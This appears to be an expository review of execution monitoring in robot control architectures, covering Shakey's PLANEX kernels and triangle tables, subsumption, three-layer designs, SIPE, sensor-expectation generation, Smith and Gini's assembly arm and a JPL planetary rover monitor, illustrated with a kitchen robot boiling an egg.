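# Execution monitoring in three-layer robot architectures, from Shakey to language-model planners

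## Checking whether a robot's action worked, and the three layers

Execution monitoring compares what should be happening as a robot carries out a plan with what its sensors detect. When the two differ, the monitor signals the mismatch so that another part of the software can deal with it. Lascarides, in *Planning and acting in the real world*, a University of Edinburgh lecture, defines it as checking whether things are going according to plan. Robots need such checks because a motor command does not guarantee the intended result. For example, a cup can still slip after a gripper closes on it.

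The problem of checking whether an action worked is about as old as robots that plan. In the early 1970s, engineers at SRI in California built checks into Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. In the late 1980s, several groups began to split a robot's software into three layers running at different speeds, and had to decide which layer should check what. The question is open again now that some robots take their plans from a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) and their movements from learned policies. When Google DeepMind (2026) released a model for such robots, it described success detection as a cornerstone of autonomy, because the robot uses the result to decide whether to retry a step or go on to the next.

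### An egg, a pot and a burner

A kitchen robot might plan to fill a pot with water, set the pot on a burner, light the burner, boil an egg and serve it.

Each of these steps is an action, which Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014), in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, define as a "world-transformation step" that helps to perform a task. An effect is a change that the action should bring about, such as a flame after the third step. A precondition is something that must be true before the action can work, such as gas in the pipe. A planner, the program that puts the steps in order, relies on one action's effects to supply another's preconditions. For example, step four needs the flame from step three.

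The planner has no direct access to the kitchen, so it works from a world model, a stored record in which the pot is on the left burner and the burner is lit. That record can be wrong. An expectation is an explicit prediction of what should be true, or what a sensor should read, at some point during or after an action. A program can't test for the flame, which is an effect of turning the knob, but it can test the expectation that the reading from the heat sensor above the burner will rise within three seconds of the turn.

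Even with better planning, a robot would still need to check whether its actions worked. *Execution Monitoring*, a survey by Fritz (2005), starts from the qualification problem, which John McCarthy named in 1977. Nobody can list every condition under which an action has its intended effect. A stove burner, for example, lights only if there is gas, the igniter is dry, nothing clogs the nozzle, and so on. Planners therefore work with short lists of conditions, and sometimes an action fails because of one that was left out. Other people using the kitchen can also change things the plan depends on.

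A planner's actions are coarse as well. Ghallab and his co-authors give the example of opening a door, which a planner may treat as a single symbol. The robot has to find the door, work out which way it swings, locate the handle, identify its type, grasp it, turn it, and then move its arm and base together without letting go. If that last movement fails, the door may be locked, but if the door had already begun to turn, something is probably in the way, and the robot may be able to move it. A report that "open door" failed would not distinguish the two cases.

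### Sense, plan, act

Until about 1985, most researchers built mobile robots on a design called sense-plan-act. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* describes its three parts: a sensing system turns raw sonar or camera data into a world model, a planner turns the model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system carries out the plan. Information flows through them in only one direction. Researchers focused on planning and world modelling because executing a plan seemed much like running a computer program, which is easy compared with writing one.

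The design had two faults that showed up as soon as robots left tidy surroundings. The first is that planning and modelling take time, and the surroundings keep changing in the meantime. Moravec (1980) gives a first-hand account in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*. His camera-guided cart needed 10 to 15 minutes of computing for each short move, so it travelled only 3 to 5 metres an hour. On a sunny outdoor run, shadows shifted by up to half a metre between moves, and the program tended to track their sharp edges. Its estimate of the cart's position drifted, and obstacles recorded early in the run were entered into the world model again in a different place, until the model showed a blocked path where the way was clear. Moravec restarted the program to clear the cart's "confused world model", but the restarted program missed a cardboard obstacle four metres ahead and the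 cart drove into it.

Besides shadows, Moravec blamed glare, poor contrast and a shortage of well-matched features. The repair he found afterwards bears directly on monitoring, because it used a prediction the software already computed of where each move would leave the cart. The program had not been using that prediction to discard bad matches between pictures. When he added it to that stage and reran the program on the pictures from the outdoor run, almost all the position errors went away. He never got to try the change on a moving cart.

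The other fault is that the program carries on with its plan after a single surprise. A program that executes a plan keeps a counter of the current step, and Gat points out that this counter implicitly encodes the planner's expectations, because the program runs step four on the assumption that the first three steps worked. If the burner does not light, the kitchen robot still lowers the egg into cold water, waits eight minutes and serves it raw. It performs every later step correctly, but in a situation that nobody had planned for. Gat uses the term "running researcher syndrome" for a form of this fault familiar to researchers who worked with real robots, in which the robot takes a wrong turn and continues with its plan while somebody chases it to hit the emergency stop.

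His account understates how much feedback the older robots used. Brooks (1986) attacked the traditional design in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, but granted that most versions of it had feedback loops inside the individual stages. Shakey's plan executor, which Fritz describes at length, tested before each step whether the facts that the rest of the plan relied on (together called a kernel) still held. Such checks existed well before 1985, but few people studied them, and even in 2005 Fritz found very little principled work on the subject.

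### Subsumption

Rodney Brooks, at MIT, went to the opposite extreme. His 1986 paper introduced the subsumption architecture, a stack of simple behaviours that each connect sensors to motors. The lowest avoids contact with objects, the next makes the robot wander, and the third heads for distant places that look reachable. A higher behaviour can override the signals of a lower one, which otherwise keeps running. The robot has no plan that could go out of date. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) argues that "the world is its own best model", provided that the robot senses it appropriately and often enough.

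The most ambitious of these robots was Herbert, which roamed the laboratory's offices and took empty soda cans from desks. The routine that found a can with a laser drove the robot until the arm faced the can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm routines monitored the wheels and began to reach once the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. If a person put a can into the hand, the arm would retract as if the robot had found the can by itself. Brooks considered it an advantage that this arrangement required no internal expectations about what would happen next.

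That is an advantage when the surroundings change, but a handicap when an action goes wrong, because a program with no expectation has nothing to compare the bad result with. Herbert was very unreliable, and according to Gat, there is no record of it ever retrieving a can without a flaw. Sensors alone can also mislead. A sonar pulse that strikes a smooth wall at an angle bounces away, so the wall is missing from the readings, and a robot with no memory of the wall may drive into it. Even Allen, the first of Brooks's robots, needed something like a monitor. Its top layer chose a heading, the obstacle-avoidance layer below it changed the path, and the top layer then had to read the odometry (distance and direction worked out from the wheels) to find out where the robot had gone and send down corrections.

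### Deliberator, sequencer and controller

Some small robots of the period did work reliably. Tooth, finished in 1989, collected styrofoam cups and carried them back to a light bulb. Tooth and a later outdoor robot together ran dozens of trials without failing, but giving either one a different task meant rewriting its control program. Around 1991 at least three groups, working more or less independently, reached much the same solution, which was to keep the fast reactions and the planner and put a third component between them. Gat's version was ATLANTIS. Another line of work led to 3T, which Bonasso, Firby and colleagues describe in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*. The two systems use different names for their layers, and the names here are from ATLANTIS.

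The controller is the fast bottom layer, a set of feedback loops that link sensors to motors. Each routine it can run is called a skill, such as following a wall or keeping a full pot level while the robot moves. In 3T this layer cycles in milliseconds. Skills should store as little information as possible, and Gat also wants them to detect their own failures. On his robot Alfred, the wall-following skill stopped the robot if it had travelled more than two metres without a valid sonar reading.

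The sequencer, the middle layer, chooses which skill to run next, supplies the details, keeps track of what has happened and handles failures. It runs in cycles of tenths of a second and does not search through possible futures. Much of its information arrives as events, which are signals from the controller that a watched condition has occurred. Alfred's sequencer was simple and effective at a 1993 robot contest. To escape from an office with three possible exits, it sent the robot towards one of them. If a time limit ran out before the position estimate showed that the robot was outside, it tried the next exit. In a maze, it checked the wall-finding skill's result by having the robot follow the supposed wall for two metres, in case it was only an obstacle.

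The deliberator handles planning, prediction and any other computation slow enough that the controller can change skills several times before it finishes. In 3T, this takes seconds to tens of seconds. For example, the deliberator would decide whether one working burner is enough to get breakfast ready by eight. 3T's deliberator directs the sequencer by passing down a plan and monitoring the results, while in ATLANTIS the sequencer is in control and calls the deliberator when needed.

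Gat justifies having exactly three layers by the kind of memory each one keeps, but he acknowledges that the boundaries came from experience with robots, not from theory. "Fast" and "slow" are relative to how quickly the surroundings change. In a world that changed slowly enough, a planner could run in the controller, and sense-plan-act would be a good design.

### Five jobs for somebody

Writers divide monitoring differently. For Ghallab and his co-authors, it consists of detecting discrepancies, diagnosing them and starting a recovery. Fritz distinguishes diagnosis from checking whether the plan is still good, and makes replanning a separate component. A split into five jobs is more useful for working out which layer does what: state the expectation, sense, judge, respond, and keep watching after the step has ended. Leaving one of these jobs out of every layer is also a design decision.

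Many omissions in monitoring begin at the step of stating expectations. Software can derive some expectations from the planner's list of effects. But Ghallab and colleagues warn that the conditions worth monitoring may be overwhelming in number, while some, such as the robot's health, belong to no particular action and so are not on that list.

According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model uses raw video to detect success and failure, instead of the still images used in earlier practice, so that it can catch failures in the middle of an action.

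Some part of the software then has to decide whether a mismatch matters. Fritz observes that almost any mismatch matters in the toy problems of the planning literature, because the modeller left out everything irrelevant. In a real kitchen most mismatches are harmless, such as a pot sitting a centimetre off centre or a radio being turned on. A monitor that stopped the robot for each of these would keep it from finishing even a simple task like boiling an egg.

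The response may be a retry, another method, a new plan or a call for help, and the time available can decide which layer responds. Alfred's reaction to a collision belonged in the sequencer by Gat's rules. But the robot detected collisions from the current in its motors, and by then the drive was already under mechanical stress. Only backing up at once would relieve the stress, so Gat put the reaction in the controller.

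The last job is the easiest to forget. Three mishaps in the kitchen show why it needs an entry of its own.

- **The burner does not light.** The effect never happened. One look at the end of the step is enough to catch this, as long as some layer has stated that there should be a flame.
- **Someone moves the pot off the burner.** The robot had put it there and had confirmed as much, correctly. The effect was real and was later undone, so a check that ran once, at the end of the step, is of no help.
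- **The burner is still on after the robot has served the egg.** Every step worked and the person has breakfast. No later step depends on the burner, and it goes on burning.

Lascarides distinguishes action monitoring, which checks whether the next action is feasible, from plan monitoring, which checks whether the whole remainder of the plan is. If the pot disappears before the burner step, and the burner will light without it, a robot using only action monitoring lights the empty burner and finds the problem when it is time to add the egg. Plan monitoring would reveal the problem straight away. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* gives the simplest plan-monitoring scheme, in which the robot watches the preconditions of every action at each moment until that action runs. This scheme would still miss someone taking the pot away once the boiling has begun, because a precondition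 covers only the start of a step. To catch that, the robot needs a condition that must hold throughout the step.

Checking the preconditions of the remaining actions cannot reveal that the burner was left on. Once the robot has served the egg, no actions remain, so there are no preconditions to check, and the plan has succeeded by every test so far. A monitor can detect the lit burner only if somebody has specified an expectation that the plan itself didn't need, such as that all burners are off when the robot leaves the kitchen. Somebody also has to decide how long the robot may assume that a fact still holds when no new observation contradicts it, which *Other Deliberation Functions* (2016), a textbook chapter, lists among the open questions about perception.

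Ghallab and colleagues leave open whether one central monitor should do all this or each level of the software should check its own work. A central monitor has to map its functions onto every level, while local monitors need some way to pass on their findings. With the burner, for example, the controller can detect a flame within milliseconds but has no record of why the burner was lit. That record is in the deliberator, which may be ten seconds into making a plan.

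## Shakey's plan executor, 1971 to 1972

Shakey's planner, STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), produced a list of steps together with the facts it had used to show that the steps would work. As the robot carried out the plan, a second program, PLANEX, checked its world model for these facts. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX.

Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, describe Shakey as about the size of a small refrigerator. The robot carried a camera, a range-finder and feelers that detected bumps. They recall that execution monitoring was relatively unexplored when they began. Most earlier work on problem solving had dealt with chess, puzzles and proofs, where actions always have the effects described. Shakey's actions often had different effects from those STRIPS had predicted.

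### How STRIPS describes an action

The world model was a collection of statements in formal logic, such as INROOM(ROBOT, R1), which means that the robot is in room R1. Each action's description listed its preconditions, its deletions (the statements the action should make false) and its additions (the statements it should make true).

The preconditions for going through a door are that the robot is in one room and that the door connects that room to the other. The deletion removes any record in the model of which room the robot is in, and the addition records that the robot is in the new room.

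Any statement that the deletions and additions leave out stays in the model unchanged. Fikes and Nilsson call this the STRIPS assumption and consider it arguably the main technical contribution of the work. It saves the planner from listing everything that going through a door does not affect. But it means STRIPS plans as if only the robot's own actions change the world.

To make a plan, STRIPS tries to prove the goal from the current model. If it can't complete the proof, it looks for an action whose additions would let the proof continue, and that action's preconditions become a new goal. Suppose the robot is in room R1 and has to fetch a box from R2. Pushing the box through the door would put it in R1, but the robot has to be in R2 to push it. The robot can go through the door to R2 straight away, so the plan is to do that and then push the box back to R1.

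To produce a plan, STRIPS proves the goal and the preconditions of every action, and it records which statements each proof used. PLANEX builds its checks from that record.

### From the plan to its kernels

The real world rarely matches the predicted one exactly, as Fikes and Nilsson point out, and the robot does not need an exact match. When Shakey pushes a box through a door, the positions of boxes in other rooms usually do not matter. For each point in the plan, PLANEX therefore computes a kernel, the set of facts that the remaining steps and the goal depend on.

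A plan with n actions has n + 1 kernels, one before each action and one after the last. PLANEX computes them starting from the end:

- Kernel n + 1 holds the facts that STRIPS used to prove the goal.
- Kernel i holds the facts that STRIPS used to prove the preconditions of action i, plus those facts in kernel i + 1 that action i does not itself add.

The facts that action i adds drop out because they don't have to be true until it has run.

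Fikes works through an example with three actions, using labels in place of real facts. The first digit of a label shows where the fact comes from. A01 was in the model at the start, and action 1 adds A11.

| | In the model at the start | Added by action 1 | Added by action 2 | Added by action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 needs | A01, A02 | | | |
| Action 2 needs | A03, A04 | A11, A12 | | |
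| Action 3 needs | A05, A06 | A13, A14 | A21, A22 | |
| The goal needs | A07, A08 | A15, A16 | A23, A24 | A31, A32 |

Kernel 4 is the bottom row, with eight facts. Kernel 3 has twelve facts, six that action 3 needs and six from kernel 4. It leaves out kernel 4's other two, A31 and A32, because action 3 will add them. Kernel 2 also has twelve, the four that action 2 needs and the eight from kernel 3 that action 2 does not add. Kernel 1 has eight facts, all from the first column, because no action has run yet.

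Each kernel is a rectangle in this table. Kernel 3, for example, is the bottom two rows without the last column. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972), Fikes, Hart and Nilsson call the layout a triangle table and credit their colleague John Munson with the idea of using a table.

If every fact in kernel i is true, and every later action has the effects in its description, the plan from action i onwards will achieve the goal. But a plan could still work even if a fact in one of its kernels is false. According to a footnote in one of the project reports reprinted in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a precondition can often be proved in several ways, and the table records only the proof that STRIPS found.

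Planning researchers now call the backward step from one kernel to the one before it goal regression. A recent blog post that borrows the title of the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, gives the formula for a goal g and an action a:

regr(g, a) = (g − additions of a) ∪ preconditions of a

The formula applies only if the action deletes nothing in g. The post also describes Moose, a planner that uses regression to learn reusable rules from example plans.

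### Searching backwards from the goal

Fikes and Nilsson reject the simplest monitor that uses kernels, which would test the next kernel after each step, continue if it was true and make a new plan if it was false. Their reasons are that it would run a step even if the step's result had already come about by chance, and that it would make a new plan when repeating an earlier step would have been enough.

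PLANEX tests the last kernel first. If it is true, the task is done. If not, PLANEX tests the earlier kernels one by one, working back towards the start. When it finds a true kernel i, it runs action i, then repeats the search from the last kernel. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS. Because PLANEX works out its place in the plan afresh each time, it doesn't need the step counter that Gat blamed for robots carrying on after a failure.

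Testing a kernel takes time because a theorem prover has to search for a proof of each fact, but the kernels overlap, so one failed proof can rule out several. In the three-action example, A15 is in kernels 2, 3 and 4. If the theorem prover cannot prove A15 while testing kernel 4, PLANEX skips to kernel 1. In general, PLANEX reads the table from the bottom row upwards and from left to right. When a fact fails, it moves to the highest-numbered kernel that does not contain that fact, and it never tests an entry twice in one search. If the failed fact came from the starting model, it is in all the remaining kernels, and the robot needs a new plan.

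Replanning after every step would have made most of this machinery unnecessary, but Fikes and colleagues judged that it would take too much computation. Their timings support this. Planning from scratch, STRIPS took 14 minutes on their PDP-10 computer to produce a seven-step plan for pushing three boxes together, including nearly two minutes to prepare the table for PLANEX. When it could reuse parts of earlier plans, it solved the same problem in under five minutes.

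STRIPS sometimes produced a plan with a pointless detour, in which one action exactly undid another. As a side effect of its backward search, PLANEX would skip both actions, because the kernel after them was already true before them. But PLANEX keeps to the old plan whenever any part of it still applies, so it can miss a shorter route that replanning would have found. The only reason Fikes and Nilsson give for this preference is that planning takes a lot of computation.

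### Three boxes and a closed door

Fikes illustrates the search with a story about pushing three boxes together. He presents it as an anticipated scenario, and not as a record of a run. The robot is in room R1 with boxes B1 and B2, and box B3 is in the next room. STRIPS makes a plan with six steps:

1. Go to B1.
2. Push B1 to B2.
3. Go through the door to the next room.
4. Go to B3.
5. Push B3 back through the door.
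6. Push B3 to B2.

The world model has three mistakes. It records the wrong position for B1, which is already touching B2. It omits B5, a box in the robot's way, and it lists the door as open when the door is closed.

At the start only kernel 1 is true, so PLANEX runs step 1. On the way, the robot bumps into B5, a box that isn't in its model. The go-to routine backs the robot away, takes a picture, adds B5 to the model and returns control to PLANEX. None of the facts in the table has changed, so PLANEX picks step 1 again, and this time the routine plans a path around B5. The robot arrives where B1 should be and touches nothing. The routine takes another picture and corrects B1's position in the model.

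On the next search, the theorem prover can show that B1 is next to B2, so kernel 3 is true and PLANEX goes directly to step 3 without pushing anything. The robot then finds the door closed, and the routine corrects the model. The plan still depends on the door being open, a fact from the starting model, so no kernel is true any more.

PLANEX now gives STRIPS each kernel of the old plan as a possible goal. STRIPS finds a five-step plan that takes the robot through a third room to B3 and brings B3 back into R1 by the same route. After those five steps the kernel before step 6 is true, so PLANEX returns to the original plan and has the robot push B3 to B2. Replanning to reach a kernel can take much less work than starting again, because a step or two is often enough to reach a point from which the old plan works.

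A filmed experiment with the real robot tested a different kind of recovery. According to Fikes and colleagues, PLANEX worked with a general version of the plan, in which some rooms and doors were left blank. Shakey's task was to block a particular doorway with a box, and the experimenters put an unexpected box in front of another door on its route. After a picture showed that the way was blocked, the vision routine located the new box, named it BOX3 and recorded that it was blocking the door. PLANEX then filled in the blanks differently, without any new planning by STRIPS, and sent the robot around through another room and the doorway it was supposed to block.

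Shakey took that picture because the model listed the room's contents as unknown. Nilsson shows that the routine for driving in a straight line did not first check for new objects in rooms with the status "known". In such a room, the robot would have found the box by bumping into it.

### The caller has to test

PLANEX depended on prewritten programs that the project called intermediate-level actions, which did jobs such as going through a door or pushing a box. STRIPS built its plans from these actions. Below them were simple commands such as rolling forward or tilting the camera. A roll also ended if the robot hit an obstacle, so its ending did not guarantee success.

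The designers thought that detecting and recovering from errors might be the hardest part of writing these routines. Errors happened most often at the lowest levels, where a routine had too little information to deal with them. An error message might have to pass up through several routines before it reached one that could handle the error, and that routine would need separate code for every message it might receive.

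Shakey's designers settled on having every routine return control in the same way, whether it had finished its job, could not be applied or had given up. Each routine recorded its findings in the world model, and the calling routine had to test the model for the result it needed. The project report described this as much simpler than having each routine "guess what its caller had in mind". Some work was repeated, because a routine might compute that it had succeeded and its caller would then compute the same thing again. In the late 1980s, reactive action packages attached a similar test to the task itself.

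The routines were tables of tests and actions, written in a language called Markov after the Markov algorithms it resembled. The interpreter read down the table until it found a true test, ran the action on that line, and usually went back to the top. The top line normally tested for the routine's goal, so these tables worked backwards from the goal as PLANEX did. For example, the lowest-level routine for pushing a box first checked whether the box was close enough to its target. It then checked whether the box's position had become too uncertain, whether the box had gone past the target, and whether it had hit a wall. The robot pushed only if all these tests were false and a feeler showed that it was still touching the box.

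A table like this can run forever. If the robot cannot reach a door, the test for "not near the door" stays true, and the routine keeps sending the robot toward the door. The interpreter therefore counted how many times it had found each line's test true. By default, it ran the line's action the first three times, and the fourth time it returned to the caller without acting. A programmer could set a different limit for any line.

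The designers admitted that a count is an indirect and possibly very poor measure of progress. They would have preferred a monitor with access to the complete state of the system that could determine whether the robot was getting closer to its goal. A limit of three might stop a routine that was about to succeed, and would let a hopeless one waste two more attempts. But it was easy to build, and it worked without anyone having to foresee why a routine would fail.

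The published algorithm for PLANEX has no limit of this kind. If an action keeps failing and the facts in the table do not change, the search will select the same action every time. Fikes and colleagues wrote at the end of their 1972 paper that if an action repeatedly fails to produce one of its listed additions, the system should remove that addition, tighten the action's preconditions or change the routine. They had no algorithm for any of these repairs.

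### Effects that went unchecked

PLANEX tests the world model and has no direct access to the world. In the story of the three boxes, every recovery depended on an action routine that had detected something and corrected the model. Without the picture of B1, PLANEX could not have determined that the boxes were already touching.

Some entries the routines wrote into the model came from sensors. For example, the routine for rolling up to a box recorded that the robot was next to it after a feeler had made contact. Other entries were closer to assumptions. After pushing a box in front of a door, the routine BLOCK replaced the statement that the doorway was clear with the statement that the box was blocking it. The description of BLOCK in Nilsson's volume includes no visual check of the doorway between the push and the update.

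In the filmed experiment, the goal was for BOX2 to block the doorway, so PLANEX had to find this fact in the last kernel. It would have found it because BLOCK had written it. If the box had stopped short and the tests inside the pushing routines had missed this, PLANEX would still have reported success.

When the vision routine discovered BOX3, it made another assumption and recorded, "perhaps optimistically" in the report's words, that the box was pushable. Shakey's next task was to move the box out of the way, and the action for doing so had a precondition that the box be pushable.

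Shakey's model included an estimate of how wrong the robot's recorded position might be, and this estimate grew every time the robot moved. When it passed a set tolerance, the robot took a picture of a nearby landmark, such as a door frame, and corrected its position. The model had no such estimate for the statement that a box was blocking a doorway, and nothing in it would prompt the robot to go back and check.

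Even when a routine did check its surroundings with a sensor, PLANEX accepted the result. Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge that it did not allow for sensor errors when a fact appeared to be false, or collect more data when it could not tell whether a fact was true. The program that checked for a clear path made such an error the first time the team ran it. With the camera pointed steeply down, it identified the texture of the floor tiles as an obstacle.

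Another gap is that PLANEX never checks whether an action added the facts that neither a later action nor the goal needs, because it leaves those facts out of the kernels. In Fikes's three-action example, action 2 also adds A25 and A26, and action 3 adds A33 and A34. The table above omits all four for this reason.

The project team intended the executor to ignore harmless mismatches. In one of their examples, a plan for turning off a light happens to leave the robot facing a certain way. If nothing depends on the direction, a robot that ends up facing another way has still done its job. Kernels offer a principled way to ignore such mismatches, because the plan determines which facts matter.

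But the plan covers only what somebody asked for. PLANEX would miss the kitchen robot's lit burner, because no step after the boiling needs the flame. Adding "the burner is off" to the goal would put it in the last kernel and make STRIPS plan a step to turn the burner off. Later researchers sorted expectations into kinds, partly to find those a plan leaves out.

Effects that are missing from an action's description are harder still to catch. Shakey had an action for pushing a box up to a doorway, but its description did not delete the statement that the doorway was clear. If the box ended up in the way, STRIPS would keep planning routes through that doorway until a routine took a picture or the robot ran into the box.

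## Expectations worked out before the action, 1984 to 1990

PLANEX compared Shakey's plan with a stored model and relied on the action routines to keep that model accurate. During the 1980s, several groups tried checking sensor readings more directly. Before a step ran, their software computed what a particular sensor should read if the step went well. The robot could then compare the predicted reading with the actual one without first turning the sensor data into statements of logic.

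### SIPE and its typed-in facts

SIPE (System for Interactive Planning and Execution Monitoring), a planner from SRI, monitored execution without such predictions. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes how it repaired plans more selectively than PLANEX, by editing the old plan instead of looking for a kernel from which to resume it. Each goal in the plan had a link to the later step that depended on it, so SIPE could work out which parts an unexpected event had invalidated.

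In one example, the task was to put block A on block C and any blue block on any red block. SIPE planned to move A onto C and blue block B2 onto red block R2, in no set order. The user ran A's move first, then typed in that another block, D, was now on R2. SIPE deduced that D had left the table and that R2 was no longer clear. The second move required a clear red block, so SIPE switched to R1, which was still clear, and left the rest of the plan unchanged. In a second version of the task, which ruled out R1, SIPE added a step to put D back on the table.

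SIPE handled unexpected facts by assuming that the robot's action had gone as expected and adding an imaginary action after it, called "Mother Nature", that caused them. It then looked for six kinds of problem, such as the last action's main effect being missing, or a condition no longer being true when it had to last until a later step. The second problem would arise if somebody took the kitchen robot's pot off the burner. SIPE could change the plan in six ways, such as substituting one object for another or turning a lost condition back into a goal. But it had no check for the same error recurring and getting the same repair each time.

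SIPE's weak point was that it depended on the user for its facts. After each action, it prompted the user for unexpected effects, and the answer NIL meant there were none. At the end of the first example, the robot's last action "ran", the user typed NIL, and SIPE printed that it had achieved the goal. SIPE therefore counted an action as successful unless somebody reported otherwise, which is the assumption behind Gat's step counter.

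Wilkins acknowledged this gap, which he called the "pixels to predicates" problem. Somebody still had to write software to turn camera pixels or ultrasound distances into statements such as "D is on R2". SIPE also assumed that every report was correct and that nothing had gone wrong beyond what it could deduce from the report. Given a report that A was no longer on B, it would deduce that B was clear, but it would not have the robot check whether B had moved.

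In *Research on Problem-Solving Systems* (1985), Wilkins proposed that the planner should pass its expectations to each sensor routine. When a robot drives down a hallway that should be empty, the ultrasound routine should alert the planner to any object ahead. When the robot is pushing a box, an object should be directly ahead, and the routine should alert the planner if the object disappears. Wilkins also wanted one vision program for confirming an expected scene and another for interpreting an unexpected one. The first could be much faster, because the planner would supply a list of objects and the angle from which the camera should see them.

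His group had not yet obtained or written any of these sensor routines. It tested SIPE's plans for an office robot on a simulator. The planner took 35 seconds to work out how to fetch an object from one room and deliver it to a desk in another, and the simulated robot completed the task.

### Adding sensor checks to a plan

*Generating Perception Requests and Expectations to Verify the Execution of Plans* (Doyle, Atkinson and Doshi, 1986) describes a program that formed part of the monitoring software for an experimental robot. The program analysed a finished plan and inserted perception requests, which are instructions to use a sensor at a given point. It also generated the value that each sensor should return. If the readings matched these values during execution, the monitor concluded that the plan was succeeding.

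In the kitchen plan, this method might start with the step that puts the pot on the burner. The program would look up the step's effect, choose a sensor that could detect it, such as a scale under the burner, and insert a request to read the scale after the gripper opened. It would store an expected reading of, say, 1.5 kilograms for the pot and its water. For the next step, it would add a request to read the heat sensor. If the scale read zero during execution, the robot would have evidence that the pot was missing, even without a vision program that could recognise pots.

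A reading can match the expectation even when the step has failed. A different pot of the same weight would pass the first check, and a burner still hot from earlier use might pass the second. A reading is evidence of success only to the extent that failure would have produced a different one. A rise in the burner's temperature is therefore a better expectation than a high temperature.

The program also had to avoid requesting a reading for every fact in the plan. Doyle, Atkinson and Doshi discussed heuristics for limiting the checks, and ways to analyse a plan at several levels of abstraction so that the checks chosen could depend on the context.

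*Predictive Monitoring Research* (Doyle, Sellers and Atkinson, 1987) gave a more definite rule a year later. It describes PREMON, a project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The rule ranks sensor readings by how much feedback they give on the processes critical to the device's current operation. The device was a 25-foot vacuum chamber for testing spacecraft. One program would simulate cause and effect in the chamber, such as a chiller cooling the nitrogen gas that in turn cools a mirror. A second program would use the results to decide which sensors to read. In 1987 only the simulator existed, and it was not connected to the chamber's sensors.

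Choosing what to check remained a research problem at JPL. Atkinson's *Telerobot Task Planning and Reasoning* lists "selective versus exhaustive" monitoring among the open issues for robots that would repair satellites. He expected predictions about sensor readings to be "approximate at best", because the models of the sensors and the world would be imperfect.

### Smith and Gini's assembly arm

Factory robots already used sensor checks, but programmers wrote them by hand. Smith and Gini wrote in *Reliable Real-time Robot Operation Employing Intelligent Forward Recovery* (1986) that code for sensors and errors often made up 80% of a robot's program. A reasonably complex program commonly took three to six person-months to develop. Smith and Gini, at the University of Minnesota, designed a system that would generate the checks from an ordinary program for the task.

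Smith and Gini (1992), in *Error management for robot programming*, describe the system on an IBM 7565, a hydraulic industrial arm with force sensors in the jaws of its gripper. In their example, the arm picks up a small part called a coupler, lifts it, puts it back in its slot and lets go. The system converts this program into a series of numbered states. Each state has at most one command for the robot and a list of sensor events, with the state that should follow each event. The software ignores any other readings. Three of the nine states work like this:

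| Command | Event that leads to the next step | Events that lead to the error state |
|---|---|---|
| Close the gripper on the coupler | The gripper completes a grasp at the right force | Nothing to grasp, too much force, gripper error |
| Lift the coupler | The arm reaches its destination | Unexpected contact, loss of contact, arm error |
| Open the gripper to release the coupler | The gripper reaches the set width | Too much force, gripper error |

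Lifting a coupler takes almost the same motor command as moving an empty gripper, but the two actions need different checks, because loss of contact matters only if the robot should be holding something.

The states also contain expectations about the parts, such as "the gripper has grasped coupler 1 at this position". The fast program writes these to a time-stamped log along with the sensor events, rather than testing them directly. In one extract, the log has an expectation that the gripper will grasp the coupler, followed by a report that the jaws stopped about 2.4 centimetres apart, which is close to the coupler's width of 2.5 centimetres in the task description.

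When an event leads to the error state, a slower program uses the log to work out where the parts are and where they should be. This is necessary because one reading can have several causes. Loss of contact suggests that the robot has dropped the coupler, but not where it landed. The slower program then plans the recovery moves and adds them as new states that lead back into the original program. It runs on a separate computer so that a long analysis cannot delay the sensor checks.

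Smith and Gini rejected the usual software method of returning to an earlier correct state. A robot cannot exactly reverse a movement, and trying may knock other parts out of place. Some operations, such as fastening, may be impossible to undo with the available tools. It can be better to leave a dropped part where it is and fetch another, and their work cell had a spare coupler for this.

Smith and Gini recorded the forces on the gripper while the robot handled couplers, and based the range of forces that counted as a normal grasp on the variation they measured. They didn't need a physical model of the grasp, but the ranges depended on the part and the action, so a new part could require new measurements.

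The expected result of the example's last step is that the coupler is back in its slot, but the step ends when the gripper reaches its set width. The program could therefore finish normally even if the coupler tipped over as the jaws opened. Shakey's routine for blocking a doorway had much the same weakness.

### A simulated drive for a planetary rover

An assembly arm can usually stop and wait for an analysis, but a rover may be sinking. Some hazards on another planet, such as dust pits and thin crusts, are hard to detect until the vehicle is already in danger. Gat, Slack and colleagues (1990), in *Path planning and execution monitoring for a planetary rover*, describe a JPL system that prepared both the checks and the responses before the rover moved. A companion paper by Gat, Firby and Miller, *Planning for Execution Monitoring on a Planetary Rover*, explains how it worked:

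1. The rover surveys the nearby ground with stereo cameras and laser rangefinders, and combines the results with a coarse map made from orbit.
2. A path planner chooses a route of five to ten metres.
3. A simulator moves a model of the rover along the route. Every few centimetres, it predicts a range of values for each sensor that is always available, such as the tilt sensor.
4. A monitoring planner finds stretches of the route where a prediction stays roughly constant. For each stretch, it sets a minimum and a maximum reading, and assigns a reflex to each limit.
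5. The rover drives. If a reading crosses a limit, the rover abandons the rest of the route and carries out the reflex.

The companion paper illustrates this with a ten-metre route between a rock outcrop and four boulders. The simulation produces these limits:

| Reading | Where or when the limits apply | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | The whole route | −10° | 10° |
| Compass heading | 0 to 2 metres | −45° | 10° |
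| Compass heading | 2 to 4 metres | −50° | −40° |
| Compass heading | 4 to 6 metres | −50° | 10° |
| Compass heading | 6 to 10 metres | −20° | 20° |
| Distance travelled | After 30 seconds | 9 metres | 11 metres |

The reflex is usually to stop. But if the front wheels suddenly spin freely and the front suspension drops, the ground has probably given way, so the rover should stop and back up. The program that runs during the drive only has to look up the reflex in a table, which takes almost no time.

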